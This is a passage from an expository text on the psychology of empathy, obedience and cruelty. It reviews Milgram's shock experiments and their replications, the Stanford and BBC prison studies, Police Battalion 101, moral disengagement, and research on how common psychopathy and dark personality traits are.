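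A general questionnaire is unlikely to predict single moments well, for the same reason that one honest act is a poor guide to the next. Another reason to doubt the scores is that, in the earlier daily-life study, they weren't linked to how much helping people reported, while day-to-day reports of empathy were. Questionnaires also partly measure how empathic people think they ought to be. Language Log's *Psycho kids today* cites a 1983 review by Nancy Eisenberg and Randy Lennon in which women scored as far more empathic than men on questionnaires, but no different when researchers measured bodily reactions or discreetly watched people's faces.

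In *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011), Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing collected 72 samples of American students, 13,737 people in all, who took the standard empathy questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. They reported that compassion had fallen most, followed by perspective taking. Newspapers in 2010 repeated Konrath's remark that students were now about 40% lower in empathy.

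Language Log re-examined the figures and found that the average compassion score had fallen from 4.06 to 3.64, or about 10%, and the perspective-taking score by about 8%. These percentages mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Comparing the drop with the variation among students is more informative. Compassion fell by about 0.65 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, roughly 74% of students in 2009 scored below the 1979 average. That is a substantial change in what students reported about themselves, but it does not suggest that a generation became psychopaths.

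Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, found that the trend then reversed, with compassion and perspective taking both rising since 2009. Two nationally representative surveys of young people showed similar rises, which makes it less likely that the result comes from an unusual sample of psychology students. According to NonProfit PRO, economic conditions explained little of the change. Konrath had told Scientific American after the first study that empathy could also rise.

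Empathy is therefore only partly consistent across people. Nearly everyone seems able to feel compassion for somebody, apart from a small minority who feel very little. But how much people feel, or say they feel, varies a good deal between individuals, and the average can change noticeably within a generation.

### Bloom's case against empathy, and Zaki's reply

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that people would often behave better with less empathy, by which he means sharing others' feelings. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares it to a spotlight because it focuses attention on one person and away from everyone else. People feel it more readily for those who are near, attractive or like themselves. It is also insensitive to numbers, so one sick child can matter more to people than a policy that would save a hundred. It can even make people cruel, because anger on behalf of a victim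 is an effective way to win support for a war. Bloom instead recommends "rational compassion", in which people care about others' welfare but use reasoning to decide whom to help.

Some of Bloom's best evidence comes from one of Batson's own experiments. In 1995 Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her remaining years more comfortable. The students could move her up the list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of the students asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. Most people would call this unfair, and the students probably would have too if they had been thinking about the other children.

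But the experiment also counts against Bloom's remedy. Batson was studying compassion, the response Bloom wants to keep, and compassion for Sheri was enough to make people move her ahead of other children on the list. Protection for those children therefore has to come from the "rational" part of rational compassion. Bloom's claim that empathy is exhausting has better support. When Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained volunteers to share the feelings of people in distressing films, the volunteers felt worse, and later training in compassion restored their good mood. The distinction between empathy and compassion is therefore useful to nurses and doctors.

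Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, replies that Bloom treats empathy as a reflex when it is closer to a skill. In *The War for Kindness* (2019) he argues that people raise or lower their empathy to suit what they want, often without realising it, and that its biases are therefore habits they can change. The Manchester supporters who helped a Liverpool fan after thinking about football for a few minutes fit this view. Karina Schumann, Zaki and Carol Dweck found in 2014 that people who believed empathy could grow tried harder to feel it when it was difficult, for example toward someone of another race or someone who disagreed with them. Sharing people's feelings, understanding them and feeling compassion usually occur together in daily life, so it may be harder than Bloom supposes to stop the sharing and keep the compassion.

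Bloom and Zaki agree more than their titles suggest. Both want people to care about those they now overlook, and both think this takes deliberate effort. But people who direct their empathy need some idea of where it should go, and Bloom is right that they can't get one from empathy itself. Zaki is also right that an idea of fairness may not be enough to make anyone act. In 2016, Emily Teding van Berkhout and John Malouff pooled 18 randomised trials of empathy training and found a moderate improvement on average. Many of the trainees were students or health workers, and the trials provide better evidence that people can learn to empathise when a course requires it than of whom they feel for a year later.

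## How readily do ordinary people harm others?

People who pity a stranger often fail to help, but most people expect that they would refuse to hurt one. In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began to test whether people would refuse to hurt someone even when a scientist told them to continue. He had the Holocaust in mind, because killing on that scale required many people to obey orders.

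*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, who had volunteered for a study of memory. Each met an experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time. The machine gave the learner no real shocks, but its 30 switches were marked up to 450 volts and labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock".

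At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session only if the teacher refused after the fourth.

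Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale psychology students had predicted that about 1% would reach the maximum. The men plainly did not want to hurt the learner. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh as they continued.

### What made people stop

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, and the famous 65% comes from only some of them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the end. Small changes in the set-up made a large difference:

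| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else worked the switches while the participant read out the questions | 92.5% |
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone | about 21% |
| Learner was the teacher's friend or relative | 15% |
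| Two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on | 10% |
| Teacher chose the strength of the shocks | 2.5% |

The last row is the best evidence that the participants were not sadists. When they could choose the shock level themselves, 39 out of 40 stopped short of the maximum, and most gave mild shocks. Participants were much less likely to give the maximum shock to a friend or relative than to a stranger, as David Hume would have expected, but 3 out of 20 still did.

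Most versions had 40 participants and some had 20, and Milgram often changed several things at once, so the percentages are rough. In the combined analysis, explicit instructions and other people's refusal mattered most. Moving the experiment from Yale to an office in an industrial town made no reliable difference, although textbooks often cite the move. Medical Xpress (2024) reports newer research confirming that people obey more when the experimenter is close and less when the learner is close.

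### Would people still do it?

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so in 2009 the American psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his replication at 150 volts, the point at which the learner in Milgram's later versions first demands to be let out. Seventy percent of Burger's 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the version he copied. About 79% of the people who passed that point in Milgram's laboratory went on to the final level, 450 volts. If the same proportion of those ready to continue in Burger's study had done so, about 55% of all his participants (0.70 × 0.79) would have reached 450 volts.

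Polish researchers have since reported even higher figures. *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017) reports that 90% pressed the highest switch on offer. According to *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026), 88% obeyed a female professor and 90% a male one. The highest switch was only the tenth of Milgram's 30, at 150 volts, which makes these figures less alarming. All 40 men in Milgram's first experiment went well past that point. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, also left out the learner's final cry to be released. So we know that people today will press the early switches, but we know much less about how many would go on to the last one.

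### Did they believe in the shocks?

Milgram wrote that almost all his participants believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Gina Perry and colleagues re-examined an unpublished analysis from his archive by his assistant, Taketo Murata. They found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. In *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, Dolan (2019) reports Perry's conclusion that most participants were defiant and that many of them refused in order to spare the man they were told to shock from pain.

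Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris dispute the view that Milgram's participants obeyed because they doubted the shocks were real, in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They say that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief in the shocks, and they ask why people would sweat and tremble over shocks they knew to be fake.

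Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports how many participants believed the shocks were real. Across the experiments, 56% of those who returned a questionnaire had defied the experimenter. Of the defiant, 62.5% said they had fully believed in the shocks, compared with 47.9% of the obedient. In a group of 100, that makes 35 defiant believers and 21 obedient ones, so about 38% of the full believers went to the end, compared with about 52% of everyone else. Perry is right that doubt made obedience easier. But more than a third of the people who had no doubt still gave a stranger what they took to be a dangerous shock, and the true share may be higher, because people who had obeyed had good reason to remember having doubts.

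The recorded interviews suggest another kind of doubt. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not*, describes work by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, who listened to what 46 obedient participants said just after the experiment. Seventy-two percent said at least once that the learner had not really come to harm. One told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He had trusted a scientist at Yale not to let anyone die, rather than seeing through the hoax. That trust was reasonable, but an authority could use it to lead him into killing someone.

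### Obeying an order or serving a cause

Milgram thought that people who submit to an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. This is the theory people usually mean by "blind obedience". The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject it in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), arguing that Milgram's participants were "engaged followers" who continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of the science.

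Haslam's team favours evidence from Milgram's fourth prod. "The experiment requires that you continue" often worked, but participants nearly always refused when the experimenter told them they had no choice. They had already resisted three times by then, so Haslam's team gave different people different prods. The University of Queensland (2014) reports that an appeal to the scientific goals worked better than an order. People in that experiment only had to attach unpleasant descriptions to groups, and Grzyb and Dolinski object that nobody got hurt. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, came closer to the original by putting 14 professional actors, each in character, through Milgram's procedure. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks, but 14 actors is a small sample on which to base a theory.

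Other results fit the theory badly. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants in the interviews mentioned the experiment's importance, whereas nearly 60% said they had been following instructions. In Poland, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues told some participants that the study was scientific and others that it was marketing research, and obedience hardly differed (*Doubting the power of prestige*, 2025). In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Megan Birney and colleagues varied how scientific a study seemed and found the expected effect in two experiments but not in a third.

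Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked recordings of 136 sessions at Yale against the rules of the supposed memory test. None of the obedient participants followed the rules throughout. On average, they broke them in 48.4% of the steps that led to a shock, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not hear it. People who later quit broke the rules in 30.6% of those steps, though the comparison is a little unfair because rule-breaking increased as the screams did and the quitters left early. Still, if the obedient participants had been committed to the science of memory, they would presumably have let the learner hear the question.

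Many participants may have continued because they couldn't face a scene, just as fear of embarrassment keeps some bystanders from helping. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of versions of Milgram's experiment in which an average of 11% of participants went to the end when they could stop without openly confronting the experimenter, and 55% when they could not. All three motives probably played a part, and which one it was matters more for prevention than for the person in the chair. If people harm others because they believe in a cause, telling them to think for themselves won't help much, since they may think about it and still approve.

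### Two mock prisons

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, had male students play guards and prisoners in a university basement. He planned for the study to last two weeks but ended it after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners and some prisoners were in distress. Zimbardo concluded that the guards' cruelty was a natural result of wearing the uniform and having power over prisoners, and that nobody had needed to tell them what to do.

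Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the organisers had given the guards rules and a daily schedule, many of them borrowed from an earlier student project in a dormitory. Some guards did not realise they were subjects and thought their job was to help produce results. On one tape, the "warden", a student working for Zimbardo, urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Haslam and Reicher quote Zimbardo telling the guards beforehand that they could create "a sense of fear to some degree".

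Zimbardo replied that he had set the general tone but had not told anyone to commit particular abuses. This is a fair point, since some guards invented their own humiliations and others treated the prisoners decently, but a study in which the organisers coached the guards can't show that a uniform is enough to make people cruel. The volunteers may also have been unusual. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one that didn't mention prison. The first attracted people who scored higher on aggressiveness and lower on empathy.

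Haslam and Reicher ran their own mock prison for BBC television in 2001, with 15 men, but did not act as its leaders. The guards never formed a united group. The prisoners did, and they successfully challenged the guards and then set up a more equal system with them. When that system started to fail, some of the men planned a much harsher regime. Haslam and Reicher conclude that people act out a group's role only when they identify with that group. Zimbardo objected that men who know they are on television behave for the cameras. In both studies, the men also influenced one another, so each prison amounts to a single case, however many men were in it. Two cases that turned out differently can't establish a law about how uniforms or identity affect behavior.

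### The men of Police Battalion 101

On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the men of a German police battalion that they were to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. Trapp was in tears. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the almost 500 men stepped forward. The others killed around 1,500 people that day.

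The American historian Christopher Browning reconstructed this in *Ordinary Men* (1992) from prosecutors' interrogations in the 1960s. Most of the policemen were middle-aged, many were workers from Hamburg, and few seem to have been fanatics when they arrived in Poland. Some dropped out once the shooting began, by asking for other duties or hiding. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of those assigned to shoot avoided it. They suffered no serious punishment, though their comrades called them weaklings. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

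Browning divides the battalion into a core of increasingly eager killers, a larger group who killed when assigned to but did not seek opportunities to kill, and a minority who refused or evaded. He gives most weight to conformity, because a man who refused to shoot left his share of the killing to his comrades and seemed to reproach them. He also draws on Milgram and notes a resemblance between the men and Zimbardo's guards. That comparison is worth little after Le Texier's critique of Zimbardo's experiment, but Browning's account doesn't depend on it.

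Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" hatred of Jews, and that the policemen killed because they thought it right. As evidence, he cited their gratuitous cruelty, celebrations, and souvenir photographs. If he was right, we can learn a great deal about Germans of that period from the battalion, but little about people in general.

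Goldhagen was right to distrust the policemen's testimony, since men under investigation for murder had every reason to hide hatred and enthusiasm. But he set aside most testimony in which the men excused themselves, which biases the evidence in the other direction. His theory also doesn't easily explain why Lithuanian, Latvian and Ukrainian helpers killed Jews too, or why Germans murdered disabled Germans and let millions of Soviet prisoners die. Browning accepts that years of propaganda had made the policemen indifferent to Jews. They were ordinary men, but they had grown used to seeing their victims as enemies, which limits what their actions show about ordinary people in general.

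The battalion's killings also limit what we can infer from Milgram's experiments. In his laboratory, obedience fell to 30% when the teacher had to touch the learner. The policemen walked into the forest beside the people they were about to shoot, and at least 80% of those assigned to shoot did so, even though their commander had offered some of them a way out. War, comrades and a racist ideology evidently influenced people more than an experimenter's instructions did. The organisers differed from both groups. Haslam and Reicher note that historians have found Adolf Eichmann, who arranged the deportations, took pride in his work and even disobeyed superiors he thought too lenient.

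### Will soldiers shoot?

A well-known opposing claim is that most soldiers can't bring themselves to kill, even when their own lives are in danger. It comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only 15 to 25% of the men in an average Second World War infantry company fired their weapons in a battle. He thought that fear of killing, learned at home and in church, held back many of the others. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, made the figure famous in *On Killing* (1995), where he argues that humans have a powerful natural resistance to killing other humans.

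Marshall said that his figure came from group interviews with hundreds of companies soon after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller looked for the data and found no sign that Marshall had collected any. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no counts of who had fired, and an assistant who went with him to many interviews did not remember him asking. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the war, in which the officers complained more about men firing too much than too little.

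Grossman also cites the more than 27,000 muskets left on the battlefield at Gettysburg in 1863. About 90% were loaded, and some 12,000 had been loaded more than once, which could mean that their owners had been pretending to fire. But a muzzle-loading musket takes far longer to load than to fire, so most dropped muskets would be loaded or half-loaded anyway. A frightened soldier might also fail to notice, in the noise, that his gun had misfired, and load it again.

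Killing does seem to distress soldiers, however. Shira Maguen and colleagues found in 2010 that among about 2,800 American soldiers back from Iraq, those who reported having killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after allowing for how much combat they had seen. Like what Milgram saw in New Haven, this suggests that many people hate doing serious harm but often do it anyway.

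### Excuses

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people with ordinary moral standards violate them. He held that the expectation of guilt normally restrains people, and that "moral disengagement" removes this restraint. They can tell themselves that the act serves a good purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They can put the responsibility on a superior or spread it over a group. They can also ignore the damage, think of the victim as less than human, or blame the victim, as one of Milgram's teachers did when complaining that the learner wouldn't cooperate: "You better answer and get it over with."

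In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students give shocks, on a ten-point scale, to groups of strangers who made bad decisions. Students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment than when they held it alone. They also chose stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe the group as animals. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo surveyed staff at three American prisons and found the most moral disengagement among those who carried out executions. The survey can't show whether this disengagement made the work possible or developed afterwards to make it bearable.

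There is some evidence that orders change how an act feels at the time. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar uses real shocks, which avoids the problem of participants doubting that the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes how pairs of volunteers take turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks. In related experiments from 2016, she and her colleagues asked people to judge the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone, which usually seems shorter to people who feel that they caused the tone. The interval seemed longer when an experimenter had ordered the key press than when people had chosen it themselves. This suggests that people following orders feel less responsible as they act, and don't only say so afterwards to excuse themselves.

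### Seeing people as less than human

Dehumanisation is the most researched item on Bandura's list. In 2015 Nour Kteily and colleagues showed Americans the familiar drawing of an ape-like ancestor turning into an upright human, and asked them to place various groups on it, from 0 to 100. On average they put Americans at about 92 and Muslims at about 78. People who placed a group lower were more willing to support treating it harshly.

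The idea that people harm others because they see them as less than human explains less than it seems to. Harriet Over, a British psychologist, argued in 2021 that propaganda usually accuses its victims of things only humans can do. Nazis called Jews vermin, but they also called them traitors and conspirators. Torturers want confessions and guards want to humiliate prisoners, and neither aim makes sense unless the victim has a human mind. Dehumanisation may matter most when the victim is an obstacle to something the attacker wants. In experiments that Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham published in 2017, people who saw a victim as less human were more willing to harm him for money, but no more willing to harm him because they thought he deserved it.

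### Violence that feels right

Rai and the anthropologist Alan Fiske go further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014), arguing that most violence is morally motivated. The people who commit it feel they should, or even must. A father who beats a disobedient son, a gang member who avenges a friend and a family that kills a daughter for "dishonouring" them all think they are putting a relationship right. On this view, their morality is still engaged, and strengthening their sense of duty could make them more dangerous. It would also explain why the men in Tania Singer's brain-scanning study seemed to enjoy an unfair player's pain.

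Fiske and Rai support this with examples from many cultures and centuries. The examples show that moral violence is common, but nobody has counted violent acts by motive in a way that could show that most violence is moral. Robbery and much sexual violence look like attempts to get something. Fiske and Rai find moral motives in some of these cases too, but they do so by counting almost any effort to regulate a relationship as moral. An abusive husband who says that his wife had to learn respect may believe it, or he may be justifying his wish to get his own way. Bandura would call it an excuse, and we can't tell from the man's own account whether Bandura or Fiske and Rai are right.

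A further objection is that moral feelings differ. Many of the people who defied Milgram's experimenter also acted on a moral feeling, which made them stop. Niemi and her co-authors report that people who put more weight on authority and traditional hierarchy are more likely to think victims deserve their misfortune, while those who put more weight on care and fairness are more sensitive to victims' suffering.

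## How many people lack conscience or empathy?

Most of Milgram's volunteers hated giving the shocks, and killing seems to distress most soldiers. But a small minority of people can hurt others with little distress or remorse. Psychologists use the term psychopathy for the cluster of traits behind this behavior, which includes callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. People have these traits to different degrees.

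Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, gave an influential description of psychopathy in the 1940s. The psychopaths he described were charming, intelligent and apparently sane, but they felt no shame and could not love anyone. He thought some would never commit a crime.

### The checklist and its cut-off

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare built on Cleckley's description to create the Psychopathy Checklist, now the standard test in prisons. A trained interviewer talks to the person at length, reads their files, and scores 20 items, such as superficial charm and lack of empathy, at 0, 1 or 2. Researchers usually call people psychopaths if they score at least 30 out of 40. Because Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, several items concern crime, including juvenile delinquency and breaking parole. A callous person who has stayed out of court can therefore score points on fewer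 items.

The checklist is slow, so most studies of the general public use questionnaires, in which people describe themselves. This is an awkward way to study people known for lying. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults, none of them from prisons or clinics:

| Method or group | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
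|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Checklist or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other methods | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The checklist gives a much lower figure than other methods, but some of this gap may be due to differences in who took part. The gap was no longer statistically significant once Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for the type of sample. The checklist's 1.2% figure also comes from only a few samples, one of which excluded men with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy.

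The cut-offs are partly a matter of convention. Most evidence suggests that psychopathy is a continuum, so a person who scores 29 differs very little from one who scores 30. Some questionnaires are scaled so that the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A Belgian study in the review counted people who scored above 70, and an Australian one counted people who scored 65 or more. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the population used to set the scale would score above 70, and about 6.7% would score 65 or more. If everybody in that population became kinder and the publisher recalculated the scale, the same percentages would qualify.

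*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) found low rates of psychopathy among 682 people under all six definitions it applied. So a few people in a hundred are very callous by the usual standards, though even a very high psychopathy score does not prove that someone has no conscience.

Psychopathy is much more common in prison. Sanz-García and colleagues put it at about 15 to 25% of male prisoners and 10 to 12% of female prisoners. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of brain research, gives lower figures for England and Wales, about 8% of male prisoners and 2% of female prisoners. Even among people who have committed homicide, only about 28% score 30 or more on the checklist, so most are not psychopaths by this standard. This fits what historians found in Police Battalion 101.

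### One person in a group of twelve

Even when few people have a trait, a fairly large share of groups can include someone who does. The chance that a randomly chosen group of n people includes at least one psychopath is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of psychopaths in the population. This is the same formula used for bystanders in a crowd.

| Group size | If 1% of people are psychopaths | If 4.5% are |
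|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21% |
| 12 | 11% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Any large organisation should therefore expect to employ some very callous people, however decent its staff are on average. This matters most where one person can do serious damage alone, for example if a treasurer can empty the bank account without a second signature. It matters less where a majority has to agree. Even if 4.5% of people are psychopaths, only about one in four million randomly chosen boards of twelve would have a majority of psychopaths.

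The calculation does not show that 42% of boards will behave badly. A callous member may never see an advantage in doing harm, or the others may stop them. A board without psychopaths can still do harm, since ordinary people can do terrible things together. Boards also don't choose members at random, so the real figure depends on whether callous people are more likely than others to gain power.

### Do callous people rise to the top?

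The 12.9% figure for organisations seems to suggest that they do, but it comes from only three studies with 668 people. One covered an advertising agency where nearly half the participants were junior employees. Another was the Australian study with the cut-off of 65. The third, by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, used the checklist on 203 American managers and executives. About 4% of them scored 30 or more, which is above the estimate for the public but amounts to only eight people.

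*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) analysed 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link was weak (Medical Xpress, 2018). In their own summary, Landay and Harms say that organisations fail to screen out men with these tendencies, while women are penalised for acting in stereotypically male ways.

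Anderson, Sharps and Soto (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, measured how disagreeable people were before they started their careers and how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people had gained no advantage in power. Their more dominant behavior helped them, but being less generous and cooperative cancelled the benefit. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports on another meta-analysis, which found that people with more psychopathic traits did their jobs worse and harmed their employers more.

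These findings are about disagreeable people in offices, who are not necessarily psychopaths. Cameron Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, though he suspected that politicians need allies too. The findings apply even less to people who seize power by force. The evidence suggests that callousness is not a reliable way to gain power, but it gives little reason to think that institutions keep callous people out.

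### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

A person might do wrong without remorse because they don't know it is wrong, because they don't feel for the victim, or because neither the knowledge nor the feeling motivates them. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair reported evidence that psychopaths lack some moral knowledge. Most people, including young children, distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think hitting a waiter is wrong whatever the restaurant's rules, but wearing pyjamas to dinner would be fine if the restaurant allowed it. The psychopaths Blair studied tended to treat both kinds of rule alike.

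Later research weakened this result. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave offenders a list of acts and told them that exactly half were wrong only by convention. Offenders with higher total scores on the checklist sorted the acts no worse than offenders with lower scores. But *Psychopaths and blame* points out that telling offenders the proportion made the task easier, and that those who scored high on the emotional items did worse.

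In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. All three groups were more willing to cause harm by flipping a switch than with their own hands, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. But the psychopaths' stress hormones did not rise during a stressful test, while the other men's did. The researchers conclude that psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it.

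Fourteen men are too few to establish that there is no difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, the psychopaths approved of the harm more often, by a margin of 20 to 40%. Marc Hauser also left Harvard in 2011, after the university found him responsible for misconduct in other research. However, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that other studies of explicit moral judgment had found no consistent deficit either. In their own experiment, though, psychopathic prisoners were more forgiving of people who had hurt someone by accident. Perhaps the victim's injury, which makes most people hesitate to excuse an accident, had less effect on them.

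According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a meta-analysis found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews newer tests that separate concern for consequences from concern for moral rules, and reports that people with more psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to the rules. The wording of the question may also matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people high in these traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. Psychopaths may know society's rules without accepting them, as an atheist can know what a church forbids.

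### Can they feel empathy if they try?

Psychopaths usually respond less than other people to signs of suffering. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which they simply watch pictures or films, so it doesn't show whether they could respond more strongly if they tried.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a study in which Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands being hurt. The offenders' brains showed less pain-like activity than other people's. This difference mostly disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to imagine what the person in the film was feeling.

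In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, Shane and Groat (2018) showed pictures of snakes, burn victims and people crying to 67 Americans on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist. The high scorers' brains responded less than the others' when they just watched. When the high scorers tried to increase whatever emotion they felt, their response rose to about the level of the low scorers who were just watching.

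For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues showed 121 prisoners pictures of everyday injuries, such as fingers caught in a door. The brains of the 37 men who scored high for psychopathy responded typically when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to somebody else. Among these men, those with the most callous and manipulative personalities also had a stronger response in a region linked with reward, which might mean that they enjoyed the thought of someone else's pain.

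Shane and Groat asked people to increase their own emotions, which may be easier for a psychopath than feeling for someone else. That doesn't explain why Meffert's result differs from Decety's, since both asked people to imagine another person's pain. Brain activity is also an uncertain measure of what anyone feels. Across the studies, psychopaths responded weakly to others' pain when nobody asked them to do more, but it's unclear how much more they can feel. If Meffert is right, many psychopaths can empathize but aren't disposed to. Ordinary people also avoided the empathy deck in Cameron's card game about two-thirds of the time, so the difference between them and psychopaths may be one of degree.

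### People who enjoy cruelty

A psychopath may hurt someone to get their wallet and not care about the pain, while a sadist is attracted partly by the pain itself. Psychologists use the term "everyday sadism" for milder sadism in people who have not committed any crime.

In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus asked about 70 students to choose between killing live bugs in a coffee grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets, and putting a hand in ice water. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs, which were protected from the blades by a hidden barrier. These students had the highest average scores on a sadism questionnaire. In a second experiment, sadistic students were willing to do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. The opponent never blasted them, so revenge can't explain their behavior. The samples were small, and many people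 who would crush a bug would never hurt a person, but the experiments suggest that some ordinary students find cruelty rewarding.

Researchers call sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) the Dark Tetrad. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* mentions links between these traits and bullying, racist attitudes and crime. People who score high on one trait often score high on the others. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that the traits share a core, which they call the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. People high in D put their own benefit first, accept or even seek harm to others, and hold beliefs that justify this. Some of them might keep those beliefs no matter how long they thought about them.

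On this view, much of what distinguishes each trait is not malevolent. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* divides psychopathy into meanness, which belongs to the shared core, and poor self-control, which need not hurt anyone. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* notes that some psychologists doubt the core is a new discovery and think it is better explained as a low score on familiar personality scales for honesty and humility, or for agreeableness. If they are right, malevolent people are at the far end of a range that includes everybody.

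Social conditions may affect where people fall on that range. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries and 144,576 people in the United States with levels of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier. People scored slightly higher on D where conditions had been worse. The University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* gives Indonesia and Mexico as examples of countries with higher scores, and Denmark and New Zealand as countries with lower ones.

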